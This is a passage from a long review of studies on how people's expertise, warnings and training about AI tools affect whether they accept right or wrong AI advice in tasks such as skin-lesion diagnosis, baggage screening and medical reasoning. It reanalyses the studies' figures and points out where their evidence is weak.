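People who can't tell good advice from bad will score between their own accuracy and the AI's, depending on how often they follow it. The 90% for birds is above both, so people must have been good at choosing when to follow the AI. They could have reached the 69% for hotel reviews without that ability, by following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements. This fits the explanation, but reviews and birds differ in other ways too. People can tell from a blurred picture of a bird that they might be wrong, whereas a fake review can look perfectly clear.

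The broader pattern could arise even if skilled people were no better at judging advice. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who disagreed with the AI accepted 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. If people did the same on both of Cabrera's tasks, and their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would get about 81% of the birds right, very slightly more than they would alone. They would get 63% of the hotel reviews right, which is 8 points better than people alone but 10 points worse than the AI. Most people keep their own answer in most disagreements, which lowers accuracy a little when they are better than the AI and a lot when they are worse.

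Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern for generative AI. They used AI agents to find papers and extract results, and collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone ($g = -0.35$). People again gained more where the AI was stronger than they were. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and they describe the comparisons between types of experiment as exploratory.

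These averages may also come mostly from people who had little chance to improve. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and reports that most of the studies left out features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. It found tentative evidence that people and AI together did better in studies that gave this feedback. Even a firm result would not show whether learning the task or learning about the AI had helped.

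### Would a trained novice behave like an expert?

The Stall Catchers results seem useful for predicting the effects of training. Middle performers were 17 points more accurate than low performers when working alone, but only 7 points more accurate with the AI. If a course turned a low performer into a middle performer, many of the extra answers she learned to get right would therefore be ones the AI would have given her anyway. Moving from the middle group to the high group would add more to accuracy with the AI, since the gap between those groups was 20 points alone and 14 with the AI.

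This forecast assumes that a trained player would use the AI as existing players at her new skill level do. But nobody assigned players to skill levels, and good players may also be more patient, replaying a video when they are unsure. Patience would help them when they work alone and make them look again when the AI disagrees. A course on the signs of a stall could raise an impatient player's unaided accuracy without changing how she responds when the AI disagrees with her.

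Experienced users are also a self-selected group, because people who are bad at a game tend to stop playing it and people who dislike IT support tend to find other jobs. They therefore differ from newcomers in more than what they have learned. The IT workers with the most experience also had more responsibility, which they gave as a reason for their caution. A newcomer who learned as much about servers from a course would not be responsible for those servers, and might accept suggestions that the experienced workers would reject. Researchers can adjust for age or job level, but they can't adjust for patience or a sense of responsibility unless they measure it.

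It may also take a lot of teaching to move people from one group to another. Stall Catchers players averaged 67% on the 20 videos with feedback and 66% on the next 40, so this practice brought no measurable improvement. This isn't a strict test of practice, because any learning during the first 20 videos would already have raised the 67%, and all the players already knew the game. Still, someone who runs a similar short exercise can't assume it has made people more skilled.

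Regression to the mean could easily mislead a hospital that tried to check this itself. Suppose it tests all its trainees on 40 scans, sends the lowest-scoring quarter on a course and then tests them again with the software. Their scores would probably rise even if the course taught them nothing, partly because the software helps weak readers and partly because some of them were unlucky the first time. To measure the course's effect, the hospital could send a random half of the low scorers on it and compare the two halves, since both would benefit equally from the software and from better luck.

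## Studies that compare professionals with novices and laypeople

Most studies of expertise and AI advice define experts by their job, qualifications or years in practice. A person can have all of these and still be no better than a layperson at the task being tested.

### Equal skill, different use of advice

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site to judge whether a tutor had praised a student well. They defined good praise as sincere, specific and directed at the student's effort instead of their talent. "You checked every step" would meet this standard, but "good job" would not because it isn't specific.

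All participants first took a training module with guidelines and worked examples. They then judged five sets of 20 responses, one set without AI and four with a verdict from GPT-4. The verdict came alone, with a written reason, with highlighted words or with both. The researchers chose the responses so that the AI was right on 16 of the 20 in each set.

Tutors followed wrong advice less often than laypeople did (66.0% against 74.4%), but they were also less accurate overall (71.2% against 74.7%). These averages include the set without AI, in which nobody had advice to follow, so the set that showed only the verdict gives a cleaner comparison.

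| | Tutors | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's verdict alone | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Right verdicts rejected | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The tutors accepted right advice 7.2 percentage points less often than the laypeople, and wrong advice 9.5 points less often. Because the AI was 80% accurate, they would have had to accept wrong advice about 29 points less often, four times the drop for right advice, to break even. Based on the published averages, rejecting more right advice lowered the tutors' accuracy by 5.8 points, and rejecting more wrong advice raised it by 1.9. The net loss of 3.9 points accounts for the whole gap between the tutors' accuracy of 70.3% and the laypeople's 74.2%.

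The tutors were also no better than laypeople at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Sensitivity ($d'$), calculated from the averages, was 0.41 for tutors and 0.42 for laypeople. The tutors accepted less of both kinds of advice.

Greater skill can't explain this, because the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy without AI. The module may have taught the laypeople what the tutors already knew, or the tutors may never have been better at applying this standard. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tutors were sceptical of the AI or confident in their own expertise, but they did not measure either. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, compared with 39), so age may be the reason rather than profession.

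The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on reliance. When participants saw only the verdict, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance ($p = 0.097$), and there was no clear sign that AI helped one group more than the other.

When the verdict came with a written reason, tutors rejected less of the right advice (15.6%) but accepted more of the wrong advice (75.0%). They no longer differed significantly from laypeople on either measure. The reasons seem to have made tutors more willing to accept advice, but not to have helped them tell right advice from wrong.

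### When agreement comes from skill

Airport security staff seem to do the opposite of the tutors. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. Both groups looked at X-ray images of bags and decided whether each bag was safe. Half of the bags contained a gun or a knife.

Half of each group, chosen at random, had an automated aid. Users could set it to flag the whole bag or draw a frame around the suspected weapon, or they could switch it off. The aid was right 75% of the time. It flagged every bag that contained a weapon, but also flagged some harmless bags and sometimes framed the wrong object.

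When the aid flagged a bag, screeners called it unsafe 76% of the time and students 58% of the time. When the aid did not flag a bag, screeners passed it 96% of the time and students 88%. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, with average ratings of 4.27 out of 7 for screeners and 3.95 for students ($p = 0.079$).

The researchers had expected the students to follow the aid more. They suggest that the screeners had a better idea of how reliable the aid was and used it to confirm their own decisions, while the students used it as a guide. But these percentages only measure how often people agreed with the aid. Like the high performers in Stall Catchers, the screeners would have agreed with a mostly correct aid more often than the students even if they had ignored it, because they found far more weapons on their own.

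Without the aid, screeners found about 76% of the weapons and stopped about 6% of the harmless bags, while students found about 48% and stopped about 11%. These are rough estimates based on each group's average $d'$ and bias. The researchers don't say exactly how often each kind of failure occurred. If the two kinds were equally common, out of 200 bags the aid flagged all 100 with weapons and 25 without.

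| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged bags called unsafe, if people had ignored the aid | 62% | 41% |
| Flagged bags called unsafe, actual | 76% | 58% |
| Unflagged bags passed, if people had ignored the aid | 94% | 89% |
| Unflagged bags passed, actual | 96% | 88% |

Skill alone would therefore have produced a gap of about 21 points on the flagged bags, slightly more than the actual 18. The flags shifted the screeners' results by about 14 points and the students' by about 17, so there is little sign that the screeners gave the aid more weight than the students did.

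Even the 14 points may be too high. Three of the 15 screeners with the aid kept it switched off, and Chavaillaz and colleagues left them out of these percentages. The percentages for students include all 15.

The aid improved the students' ability to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones ($d'$ was 1.49 with it and 1.15 without), but it barely changed the screeners' ability (2.33 and 2.29). It also made both groups more willing to stop a bag. By the same rough estimate, screeners with the aid found 84% of the weapons instead of 76% and stopped 9% of the harmless bags instead of 6%. An airport might well want that trade, since missing a weapon is much worse than searching a harmless bag.

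### Doctors who keep their own answers

The 223 dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study rarely took the AI's advice (RAIR 10%, RSR 86%), although the researchers had told them it was about 80% accurate. They were right on about 64% of the skin lesions on their own and 65% with the advice. They would have reached 79% if they had always followed it.

The scoring may have understated how much the doctors followed the AI's advice. Doctors answered by moving a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and anything from 41 to 60 counted as wrong. A doctor who first rated a malignant lesion 35, then moved to 58 after the AI advised "malignant", counts as having rejected the advice, even though she moved a long way towards the right answer.

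This study had no novices to compare the doctors with, but Küper and Krämer had earlier given a similar test to 244 laypeople, who had to identify the art period of each image. Liu (2026) reanalysed both sets of data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. In each test, the AI was wrong on five of the 24 images.

| | Laypeople judging art | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 31% | 10% |
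| RSR | 67% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the five images with wrong advice, before the advice | 51% | 51% |
| Accuracy on the same images, after the advice | 34% | 44% |

(Liu averages each person's score, so the RSR for dermatologists is slightly different here.)

Wrong advice lowered the laypeople's accuracy by 17 points and the dermatologists' by 7. Liu warns against drawing strong conclusions from this difference because both the tasks and the people differed. The dermatologists were about 14 years older on average and were doing something close to their daily work. The laypeople were judging paintings, where a mistake is much less serious than missing a cancer.

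The dermatologists' better result also does not show that they were better at spotting wrong advice. RAIR and RSR add up to about 97% for the laypeople and 95% for the dermatologists, so both groups accepted wrong advice at least as readily as right advice. The dermatologists lost less because they accepted less advice of any kind. Among the laypeople, those who got the most right answers on the five images with wrong advice tended to do worse on the other 19 (correlation −0.42), as one would expect if some people resist all advice more than others. This link was weaker among the dermatologists.

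The dermatologists with more years in practice relied on the AI less and trusted it less, but they were about as accurate as their less experienced colleagues, both before and after the advice. With AI, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.3% among those with up to five years of experience and from 64.1% to 65.2% among those with more than five. The similar accuracy may be partly due to the test, which showed only single images without the patient's history, so experienced doctors could not use everything they had learned.

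### More confident but hardly more accurate

The clearest sign that professionals might resist bad advice better than novices comes from a very small experiment on autism diagnosis. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) recruited 21 clinicians, 11 who had completed their medical training and 10 who had not. Each clinician read the notes on four real children and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the children, software suggested a diagnosis and underlined behaviours that matched the diagnostic criteria.

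| Right decisions | Training completed | Still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Software's suggestion was right | 9 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Software's suggestion was wrong | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

The trainees seem to have accepted every wrong suggestion from the software, while most of the trained clinicians' decisions were right even when its suggestions were wrong. The interaction between training and the software's correctness is statistically significant ($p = 0.031$), but the evidence for it is very weak because it depends on ten decisions with wrong suggestions, and the test treated decisions by the same clinician as if they came from different people.

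The researchers also accidentally left the child's correct diagnosis, autism, in the text of one of the two cases with a wrong suggestion. That case supplied six of the ten decisions, so excluding it would leave only two per group.

Leroy and colleagues describe the trained clinicians' behaviour as "productive skepticism" that could sometimes become excessive. That may be so, but these clinicians made the right decision 56% of the time when the software was correct and 68% of the time when they had no software. Correct suggestions are unlikely to have made their decisions worse, so I think the difference is due to chance.

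Across all 84 decisions, clinicians who had completed their training were much more confident than trainees, averaging 1.48 against 0.92 on a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident). But without the software, they were right only slightly more often (68% of the time, against 65% for trainees), at least on these eight cases.

Confidence was also higher with the software, at 1.33 compared with 1.09 without it. This difference is described as significant in the paper's discussion, but its p-value is 0.058, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The software did not improve accuracy. People were right 57% of the time with it and 67% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

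### Why professionals rely more in some fields than others

Medical research as a whole does not show that experts always resist advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, 34 of which looked at expertise, usually defined by years of experience or level of training.

- Ten studies measured how expertise affected the use of advice. In five of them experts followed the AI less often than others, and the other five found no clear relationship.
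- Five studies measured attitudes. In four of them experts trusted the AI less or found it less helpful.
- Seventeen studies compared how much AI improved performance. Experts and non-experts gained about equally in nine, non-experts gained more in six, and experts gained more in two.

Some of the differences between fields come from how researchers measure reliance. The screeners looked more reliant than the students because researchers counted agreement with the AI as reliance. The tutors, however, really were less willing than the laypeople to accept advice, although they were no more skilled. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* avoids the problem of counting agreement by comparing doctors' decisions about Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet, before and after AI advice. When the AI was right, non-experts were more likely than experts to correct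 a wrong diagnosis.

How expert people feel may matter more than how skilled they are. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) argues from earlier research that people discount advice mainly because they feel competent, whether or not they have credentials. It cites, for example, a study by Logg and colleagues in which professional forecasters used an algorithm's advice less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Feeling competent would explain the tutors' results well, and perhaps those of the experienced dermatologists, although neither study tested this directly.

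Wolczynski and colleagues also ran an experiment on personal finance decisions in which the AI's advice was always sound. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance got no feedback, but they still accepted less of the advice as the experiment went on. The researchers think these people grew tired of comparing each recommendation with their own view.

To test this, the researchers had the AI give some participants advice on only some decisions, chosen at random. Self-rated experts then accepted more of the advice they got, and their acceptance fell less over time. People who rated their own expertise low tended to accept less. Since the quality of the advice was the same in both versions, professionals may reject good advice partly because they get too much of it. In a field study by Lebovitz and colleagues, radiologists in two of three hospital departments found dealing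 with an AI's findings so demanding that they stopped using them.

But confidence does not always make people resist advice. The screeners rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 and the students at 4.4, yet the flags influenced both groups by similar amounts. The screeners may have accepted advice more easily than the dermatologists because the aid could show them where to look. A screener who sees a frame around a dark shape can look again and recognise a knife. The dermatologists saw only the AI's position on a scale, which gave them no reason to change a diagnosis they had already made.

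The consequences of a mistake probably matter too. For a screener, following a flag is usually the safe choice, because stopping a harmless bag leads only to a short search. For a dermatologist, wrongly calling a lesion malignant could lead to unnecessary surgery, and wrongly calling it benign could leave a cancer untreated. With no safe choice, she may prefer the answer she can justify herself. The senior IT workers who refused to run a script they had not checked gave a similar reason.

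Professionals also differ in whether they have a firm opinion of their own. The dermatologists judged images from their own field. In the pilot study, participants, who were mostly nurses, judged short descriptions of primary care cases and accepted half of the wrong recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. A specialist with a firm opinion may therefore ignore advice that is hard to check, while a nurse without one may accept it.

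These comparisons are a poor guide to the effects of a course in the task. The tutors used advice differently from laypeople although they were no better at the task, so a course could improve people's skill without making them behave like professionals. If a course instead gives trainees a certificate and more confidence but little extra skill, they may start to reject good advice, as the tutors did. A hospital could check for this by testing trainees on scans with known answers before and after the course and asking them each time how many they think they got right.

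Senior staff may need the same test. When the dermatologists disagreed with the AI, it was right 71% of the time, yet they nearly always kept their own answer. They knew the AI's overall accuracy, but the researchers did not show them which of its answers were right until the end, so they could not learn during the test how often it was right when they disagreed with it.

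## Experiments that train people about the AI tool

Training about an AI tool can teach users how often it is wrong or which of its answers to doubt. The dermatologists knew only how often the AI was wrong. An instructor can tell a trainee that scan software makes mistakes and that she should be careful, or teach her which kinds of scan it tends to get wrong. These two lessons should have different effects.

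### General caution and knowledge of specific failures

Suppose a trainee is right on 60% of scans on her own, the software is right on 80%, and she follows every mark it makes. A warning then leads her to ignore the software on 20 scans out of 100 and decide for herself. The warning doesn't identify the wrong marks, so the software is right on about 16 of those 20 scans. She is right on only 12, so her overall accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

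Suppose instead that her instructor tells her the software often fails when there is a shadow close to the ribs. The software is right on only 8 of the 20 scans like this. If she ignores the mark only on these scans, she again gets 12 right, and her accuracy rises to 84%.

| | Right marks accepted | Wrong marks accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every mark | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| General warning, decides alone on any 20 scans | 92% | 88% | 76% |
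| Knows about the ribs, decides alone on those 20 scans | 96% | 64% | 84% |

Even the lesson about ribs leads her to reject a few correct marks, because the software is sometimes right on those scans. But she rejects far fewer correct marks for each wrong one.

If $\delta$ is the share of all cases that she decides for herself, and on those cases she is right with probability $u$ and the AI with probability $a$, her accuracy changes by

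$$\delta\,(u-a)$$

A general warning should therefore help people who are better at the task than the AI and harm people who are worse. Knowledge of specific failures can help both, as long as the person does better than the AI on the cases where it fails. (A warning might also make people look more carefully, which would raise $u$.)

### Instructions to stay sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments, with 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online. Some participants sorted geometric shapes into two types, using rules they had worked out from examples. The others sorted real photographs from AI-generated images. Everyone classified 216 images, first alone and later with advice from a simulated AI. The AI's accuracy was about 90% for the first third of the session with advice, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and then returned to 90%.

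The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the AI was very good at the task but could make errors, and that they should use its answers. They gave the other group the same information, but added that AI errors can be very obvious to people and that human intuition is a useful guide to the less obvious ones, so participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

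The cautious group gained slightly less from having the AI. Their $d'$ for telling the two kinds of image apart rose by 0.85, compared with 0.89 in the other group. At their level of performance, that is a difference of about half a percentage point in accuracy. The researchers write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but in their discussion they describe no overall change with a small tendency to get worse. The second description fits the numbers better, because the likely ranges for the two groups overlap almost completely and the cautious group did better in one of the four experiments.

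Right advice helped the cautious group less than the other group ($d'$ rose by about 1.4 instead of 1.5), and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong advice also harmed the cautious group slightly less, but that difference could easily be chance. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from general caution, though both differences are very small. The groups did not differ in how often their answers matched the AI's, or in how often they switched to its answer from the one they had given alone. Their trust ratings were also similar.

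This was a mild test of warnings, because both groups heard that the AI could make errors. It measures the effect of adding a call for caution to that information. The advice to use intuition may also have been bad advice for some images. The researchers cite a study by Miller and colleagues in which people systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones.

Results from other warnings are mixed. Metzger and colleagues found that a disclaimer shown before a conversation with a chatbot did not change what people thought of its answers. Bo and colleagues found that people overrelied less when a disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout. People may forget a warning they read once at the start.

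### Stressing the risk of error

A warning looked more useful in a task that people could already do well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes three experiments in which people played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient was ill. Participants had to pass a short practice test before continuing.

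They then classified 60 samples with an AI's verdict on the screen. The AI was wrong on 10 of them, always on the same kind, such as samples with 60% dark cells and 40% light ones. The researchers then switched the AI off and gave everyone another 25 samples to test whether people had picked up the AI's bias and would keep making its mistakes without it.

In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, read that 80% were correct, or read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people online, half read that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who got the warning but worked without AI throughout.

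The table shows how often people made errors on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. While the AI was on, each of these errors meant that the person had followed its wrong advice. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| | AI on, warned | AI on, not warned | AI off, warned | AI off, not warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment ("20% wrong") | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
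| Second experiment (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Third experiment (general warning) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

In the third experiment, people who never had the AI made errors on only 4% of these samples in the first phase and 6% in the second. The warning therefore did not prevent most of the harm while the AI was on.

Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning protected people after the AI was gone, because unwarned people then made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, and warned people did not. But the direct comparison between warned and unwarned people was not significant. The three experiments together are better evidence of some protection, because warned people made 9 to 14 points fewer of these errors in each. However, on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no right answer, warned people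 leaned towards the AI's earlier verdict about as much as unwarned people did.

The claim that stating the risk of error works better than stating the accuracy has the same problem. In the first experiment, people who read "80% correct" followed wrong advice on 20% of the samples, which put them between the other two groups, but they did not differ significantly from people who read "20% wrong". Kim and Song, whose work Vicente and Matute discuss, also found no difference between the two wordings, though people who read either one were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than people who were given no information.

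In these experiments, warned people rejected hardly any more correct advice than unwarned people. In the second experiment, warned people rejected about 1.5% of the AI's correct verdicts and unwarned people about 1.2% (calculated from the error rates). The ease of the task can explain this small difference, although it is also what one would hope to see from teaching people about specific failures. In the third experiment, people without AI were right on about 97% of the 60 samples, and the AI was right on 83%. Someone who ignores the AI's verdict and counts the cells herself will nearly always be right, so being cautious leads her to reject very few correct verdicts.

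People without the AI were right on about 97% of the samples, compared with about 94% for people with it, whether or not they had been warned. A hospital has no reason to buy software that is worse than its staff. But the result matters for software that is better than the staff overall and much worse on some kinds of case.

Knowing how often the AI was wrong did not stop people from following its wrong advice either. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed the most wrong advice, even though they later estimated its error rate at 22%, which was closer to the true 17% than the estimates of the two informed groups. They seem to have noticed that the AI made mistakes, but either did not work out that it always made them on the same kind of sample or did not act on it.

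The warning did not noticeably change trust. In the third experiment, warned people rated their trust in medical AI at 6.2 out of 9 and unwarned people at 6.3. People with higher trust followed more of the wrong advice in all three experiments (correlations of 0.35 to 0.42), but they rated their trust after the task, so following the AI may have raised it.

### Experience of the AI's failures

People might learn more from seeing an AI fail than from reading that it can. The sceptical-instruction experiments offer some evidence on this, because every participant went through a long stretch in which the AI got worse. They did fairly well during that stretch, with a $d'$ that corresponds to about 75% accuracy if they favoured neither answer, while the AI averaged 60%. But when the AI recovered, they did no better with it than before it got worse (about 84% both times, against the AI's 90%).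 Nobody told them which answers were wrong, so they could learn only from the errors they noticed.

Their trust changed more than their behaviour. It fell once the AI had dropped to 60% and below, and did not recover when the AI did. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite direction, but the results and discussion both describe a fall.)

Early failures may have a stronger effect. Vicente and Matute cite studies by Nourani and colleagues and by Vered and colleagues in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less. In the study by Vered and colleagues, simply telling people about the AI's limits and possible sources of error did not stop them from following wrong recommendations. However, people who see an early failure may also reject good advice.

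He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried to give people a more balanced experience. Gadiraju and He had also worked on the logic tutorial. The 234 online participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They judged ten reviews, did an exercise with eight more, then judged another ten. In both sets of ten, they answered first, then saw the AI's verdict with ten highlighted words as an explanation, and could change their answer. The AI was right on eight reviews out of ten.

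For their exercise, 177 randomly chosen people debugged the AI. They saw its verdict and the highlighted words, corrected any highlights that seemed wrong, and said whether they thought the verdict was right. They then learned whether the verdict was right and which highlights they had missed. The remaining 57 people judged the same eight reviews with the AI's advice but without feedback. Debugging involved judging reviews and learning the right answers, so it taught people a little about the task as well as about the tool.

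| People who did the debugging exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with advice | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| RAIR | 38% | 30% |
| RSR | 64% | 61% |

RAIR and RSR both fell after the exercise. If it had only made people warier, RSR should have risen. People accepted about 72% of the AI's right verdicts before the exercise and 68% after it, but their acceptance of wrong verdicts rose from about 53% to 58% (calculated from the averages). Their trust in the AI fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

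The evidence that the exercise caused the decline is weak. He and colleagues found no significant differences in how much each group changed, including the group without the exercise. They suggest that an early look at the AI's weaknesses led people to underestimate it. That is possible, but people may also have been tired by the second set, since the session took 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30.

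The order of the eight reviews made no significant difference either. RAIR fell furthest, from 43% to 29%, among people who started with the AI's worst answers, and He and colleagues advise against giving users a bad first impression. This is sensible advice, but their experiment provides only weak evidence for it.

I think the content of the exercise better explains its failure. The AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews in the exercise, but on only one in five of the others. People already thought it was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight. An exercise in which it was wrong half the time was unlikely to correct them, and their estimates hardly changed.

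The exercise also gave people no way to tell where the AI fails. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI's verdict was right as often as it was wrong, both when the highlights were helpful and when they were unhelpful. The most anyone could learn from the eight reviews was that the AI is often wrong and that its explanations don't show when. The researchers wanted people to see that neither the advice nor the explanations were always reliable, but this amounts to another general warning. In 2022, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag instead proposed using selected examples to teach people when to defer to an AI, an approach that He and colleagues list among earlier tutorials. Such examples can teach people about specific failures only if the failures have something in common that people can recognise.

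### General AI courses

Doctors who had taken a much longer course still followed wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

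Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, including how well they used the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases for physicians with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% for those with flawed ones. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, physicians with flawed recommendations got the top diagnosis right in about 62% of those cases.

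Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes the errors as subtle but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

The trial does not show whether the AI course worked, because every physician had taken it and the researchers randomised only the errors. Physicians without the course might have been misled more often, or less often if the course had made the others more comfortable with ChatGPT. The trial does show that a medical degree and 20 hours of general AI training do not prevent substantial overreliance. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 physicians, has the same limitation, because all of them had had AI training too.

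In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. The advice again contained serious errors in three of the cases. A randomly assigned group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating averaged the judgements of three other language models. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice.

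The likely range for that gain is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the case ratings. The ratings seem the more likely cause, since a single accuracy figure gives a physician no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another. But on-screen ratings are not training. They flag suspicious advice for the physician, who would lose that help if the hospital removed them.

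The most promising results came from a course for schoolchildren. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. All were aged about 13 to 15 and attended the same French school. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils also practised on topics unrelated to the later test. They predicted whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

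Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which they could use or replace with their own. Three of the six prompts left out important information and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers, but nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a good prompt | 74% | 79% |
| Accepted a poor prompt | 52% | 67% |
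| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59% | 28% |

Pupils from the workshop accepted clearly fewer poor prompts and only slightly fewer good ones. They were also better at judging the chatbot's answers in light of the prompt's quality, and their final answers to the science problems were modestly better.

This result calls for caution because the school's timetable determined which classes got the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. The drop for poor prompts was larger than the drop for good ones, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$), so the workshop may have made pupils more sceptical of all suggestions. The researchers also supplied the prompts, so rejecting one is not the same as rejecting an AI's advice. The follow-up questions are more relevant to reliance because pupils asked them after seeing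 an answer from the chatbot, and the difference in these questions was large.

### How well the predictions hold up

The experiments with warnings fit the prediction that general caution helps only people who are better than the AI. In the tissue experiments, people were far better than the AI, and warned people followed wrong advice less often, with almost no drawback. In the sceptical-instruction experiments, people working alone were right on roughly two-thirds of the images, judging by their $d'$ scores, and the AI was right on about 80% overall. The instruction made people benefit less from right advice without clearly protecting them from wrong advice. People judging hotel reviews were also worse than the AI, and after the debugging exercise they accepted right advice less often and performed worse. But these experiments differ in many other ways, and the effects were mostly small or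 uncertain, so they support the prediction only modestly.

These experiments provide much less evidence about the effects of knowing an AI's specific failures, because they mostly didn't teach any. Participants in the tissue experiments read that the AI could be wrong, but not that it failed on one kind of sample. The physicians' course covered language models in general. The school workshop came closest, since it taught pupils that a chatbot is likely to answer a vague prompt poorly. Their results were in the predicted direction but did not confirm the prediction.

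The tissue task would be a good way to test this prediction. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive either the general warning or a warning that the AI often goes wrong when the two colours are nearly balanced. If the prediction is right, the second group should follow wrong advice much less often and keep following the AI on other samples. To show that this matters in practice, researchers would also have to make the task hard enough that people need the AI's help on those other samples, because in the current version people who rejected all of the AI's advice would still do very well.

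The benefit of specific knowledge about the tool also depends on the user's own skill at the task, and better teaching about the tool can't remove that limit. The trainee who learned about the ribs gained because she was right on 12 of those 20 scans and the software on only 8. If she were right on only 6, she would do worse by deciding for herself, even though she knew exactly when to distrust the software. She would first need to learn how to read scans of that kind, or to pass them to someone who can.

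## Studies of task knowledge and tool knowledge together

A person who knows the task may still not know which of an AI tool's answers to check. The table shows what people can learn from each kind of training.

| What she needs to know | Task training | Tool training |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Yes, this is its purpose | No |
| Her own limits | If it includes feedback, especially on hard cases | Only if she sees her results beside the AI's |
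| The AI's accuracy | No | Yes, and a single sentence can state it |
| The AI's typical errors | No, though she may recognise more of them when she sees them | Only if the course covers them |

For example, a radiologist who is new to a hospital may read scans very well but know nothing about the hospital's software. A technician there has logged the software's errors for a year but can't read a scan. When the software marks a scan clear, the technician knows that it often misses tumours near the ribs, but he can't tell whether this scan shows one. The radiologist could find the tumour if she looked closely. But if she has eighty scans to read and doesn't know that the software often misses tumours near the ribs, she may only glance at the ones marked clear.

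Two studies from 2026 measured both kinds of knowledge in the same people, although both relied on people's own ratings of what they knew.

### Saving energy with a chatbot

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026) had 85 people play a homeowner who wants a lower energy bill. The researchers gave ChatGPT appliance energy readings from a real house in Austin, Texas. Participants could talk to ChatGPT for as long as they liked, and then named the five behaviour changes they thought would save the most.

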